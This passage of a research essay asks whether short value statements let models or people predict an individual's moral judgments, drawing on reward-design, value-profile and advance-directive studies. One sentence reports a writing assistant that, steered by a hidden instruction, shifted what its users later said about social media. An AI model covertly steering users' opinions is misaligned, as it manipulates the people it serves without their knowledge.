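The interviews improved predictions on all three topics, although for email addresses only one type of question produced a significant gain. The loaf of bread topic had about 30 people per method, too few to establish whether the interviews worked better than people's own descriptions.

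GPT-4 predicted people's judgments of email addresses slightly less accurately when given their own descriptions of a valid address than when given no description. The difference could be chance, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". That rule is easy to understand, but a reader who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that this participant would reject the ".edu" address.

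The new cases also made people less satisfied with their descriptions. On a seven-point scale, people who had written about stealing bread rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.4 before seeing the cases and 4.8 afterwards. Among people who had written about articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. The question was worded slightly differently the second time, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a values study could easily have participants judge a few new cases and then rate their card again, since they may discover only then what it leaves out.

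### A personal definition of respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, used prediction to test a longer conversation about a single value. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, builds a personal reward model, which is a program that scores an AI system's behaviour on one person's behalf. For a value such as respect, it works as follows:

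1. The software groups recordings of an AI agent by how it behaves and shows the participant one from each group. The participant explains in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up garbage.
3. The participant says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter. If their definition has changed, they can go back and explain the recordings again.
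4. The software finds a recording that the model is unsure how to label and asks the participant to explain that one too.
5. A language model reads the conversation and labels new recordings as the participant would. This is the personal reward model.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character collecting apples in a simple grid world was respectful to its neighbours, each of whom owned an orchard. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Afterwards everyone labelled the same 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the predictions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports the same studies and main results.

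| Basis of the prediction | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on that person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so random guessing would score about 50%. The neural networks had 30 labels from each person, while the conversations covered only about four to six examples.

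The full conversation improved predictions by 9 points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 points in the second (4 to 27). According to the 2024 paper, the comparison model used only what participants had written before the reflective dialogue began. Blair and colleagues credit structured reflection for the improvement. They may be right, but the full system also had more text, and some of its advantage may have come from the extra explanations.

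The last row of the table helps show how personal the judgments were. Pooling everyone's labels was useless for respect, which participants defined using 12 different features, with only one pair using the same set. For the car, the pooled network did much better than the personal conversations, so much of what made people predictable was shared across the group.

Neither paper tests how well the model predicts one participant's labels from another participant's statement. This control would have required no new participants, because everyone labelled the same cases. The first study had 420 possible pairings of one person's conversation with another person's labels. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the 68% was specific to the individual.

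The conversation also influenced the judgments that the model later predicted. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had changed or narrowed their definition of respect. If the model suggests that garbage matters, and the participant agrees and labels the cases accordingly, the prediction succeeds without showing that the participant cared about garbage before. Li and colleagues compared the answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions, and found no such influence. Researchers could check for it by also having the model predict judgments collected before the conversation.

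### When the reader is a model

The predictor in all of these studies was a language model. This makes large tests affordable, but it changes what the result means.

The model in the studies by Blair and colleagues read a whole conversation with explained examples, so the accuracy figures show how well a model can predict a person from a transcript. A values card is far shorter. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how much information a short description preserves. They had one model summarise a person's ratings as a "value profile" and trained another to predict the person's remaining ratings from it. On four large datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the predictive information in the original ratings. The human raters came from existing datasets and had no chance to say whether the profiles were right, so the result concerns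 only prediction.

The same study shows why the choice of another participant's card matters. On two of the datasets, one about political opinions and one about toxic language, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles predicted their ratings about as well as using a separate profile for each person. If another participant belongs to the same group as the author, their card may therefore predict the author almost as well as the author's own. The author-specific gain would then be close to zero even though the author's card is accurate. This could easily happen in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial, where most participants probably shared a card with someone else. Researchers should therefore compare a card with both similar and dissimilar ones.

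A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the statement. Blair and colleagues had to convert the grid world into rows of letters because models that accept images did badly on it, so some of the errors may come from misreading the scene. According to the 2025 paper, the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

A model may understand more from a card than people would. If the same model drafts the card and predicts from it, it may interpret a phrase the same way both times, but in a way no human reader would guess. Researchers can use a different model as the reader and have people repeat part of the test. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) defends using models in place of human readers by citing evidence that their success correlates with people's ratings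 of how useful an explanation is. That evidence comes from explanations of AI systems, and moral judgments may be harder. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate their participants, its results resembled the human ones for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions.

A correct prediction can also rest on a misunderstanding. According to *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models can judge whistleblowers' characters much as people do while attributing different motives to the whistleblowers. Similarly, a reader might correctly predict that a parent will take the computer away but think the parent is doing it as a punishment, when the parent wants to make room for other interests. Asking readers to give the author's reason along with each prediction, and asking authors whether that reason is right, would reveal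 such misunderstandings.

### Doctors reading their patients' wishes

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to predict someone's judgments from a value statement that a model helped write. Medicine has an older version of this test, because doctors sometimes have to treat unconscious patients based on an advance directive, a document that records which treatments the patient would want.

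Koenig, Asendorf and colleagues (2022), in *“SpezPat”- common advance directives versus disease-centred advance directives*, gave patients with advanced lung cancer either a general advance directive or one about the likely complications of their disease. The patients filled it in, then said whether they would want treatment in nine situations. Four doctors predicted these answers from the completed forms, and got 83% right with the specific form and 60% with the general one.

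This fits the idea that specific statements make it easier for others to predict what their author wants, but only 15 of the planned 60 patients completed the study, six of them with the specific form. That form also let patients rule out particular treatments for particular complications, so doctors may have made some predictions by doing little more than looking up the answer. In two situations the doctors were right about every patient in both groups, which suggests that nearly all the patients wanted the same thing. A group of doctors predicting without any form would have shown how well they could guess.

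Discussing someone's values may improve predictions of their choices less than one would expect. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial in which 30 older women each discussed their values with the person who would make decisions for them. On 27 of 30 hypothetical medical decisions, these pairs did not agree significantly more often than 30 pairs who had not had the discussion. With so few pairs, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. In another experiment, by Peter Ditto and colleagues, predictions also did not improve. If knowing someone for years and discussing their values doesn't reliably make their choices predictable, we shouldn't assume that a card from a 15-minute interview will.

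### Legible without being endorsed

Legibility helps in studying endorsement because it exposes statements that nearly anyone would accept. Students in Forer's experiment rated the sketch highly, but a reader could not have used it to tell one student from another. If participants rate their cards highly but readers predict no better with the right card than with someone else's, the high ratings are probably due largely to general wording. The ratings may still be sincere, since a person can wholeheartedly believe in being kind. But a reader who knows only that someone approves of "be kind" can predict very little about what that person would do.

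Success in the test is harder to interpret, because a statement can fit someone's judgments without being a value they endorse. A clear statement that doesn't fit its author should produce wrong predictions, as the rule about email addresses did. But Watson gives the example of a person raised to avoid divorce in all cases. If that person still advises friends against divorce out of habit, a card about preserving marriage would predict the advice, even though on reflection they reject the reasoning behind it.

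Persuasion creates a similar problem. In the writing experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, a reader who saw only the assistant's hidden instruction would have predicted what its users later said about social media a little better. The instruction was legible, but it was not a statement of anyone's values. A legibility test therefore can't replace asking how someone came to hold a view.

### Values people have not yet lived up to

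The test can also be unfair to a value that someone sincerely endorses. The father who shouts at home most evenings may want to be patient, so a reader who uses his card about patience to predict his behavior will often be wrong. It is fairer to predict what he thinks he *should* do, because he may condemn the shouting even as he does it.

A new value may also take time to affect a person's judgments. A mother who has just realised that she cares about her son's curiosity may still say "take the computer away" when asked for a quick verdict, because that is what she has always said. Participants in the study of respect labelled 50 cases in under 14 minutes on average, or about 16 seconds per case, so their answers were mostly quick verdicts. In the study of the self-driving car, one participant said they went by "vibes" in several difficult cases.

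Researchers could therefore also have readers predict the author's reconsidered judgments. The author first answers each new case quickly. A few days later, they read the strongest considerations on each side, take as long as they like and answer again. The author should not see the card either time, since they may simply apply it as a rule. The considerations should come from a fixed text, because a chatbot could steer the author back towards the card.

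Suppose, again with invented figures, that readers make one set of predictions and the researcher compares it with both sets of answers:

| What the reader sees | Matches with quick judgments | Matches with reconsidered judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The author's card | 62% | 74% |
| Another participant's card | 60% | 63% |

The author-specific gain rises from 2 to 11 points. A researcher who tested only quick judgments would have dismissed a card that fits what people conclude after thinking. The second row is needed because reconsidering might move everyone in the same direction, such as towards milder answers, which would improve the predictions from almost any sympathetic card.

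Authors may still remember their card and try to answer consistently with it. To measure this effect, researchers can have some participants reconsider the cases before interviewing them, so that they have no card to remember. If an author's reconsidered answers fit another participant's card better than their own, researchers can show the author both cards and ask which they would now keep.
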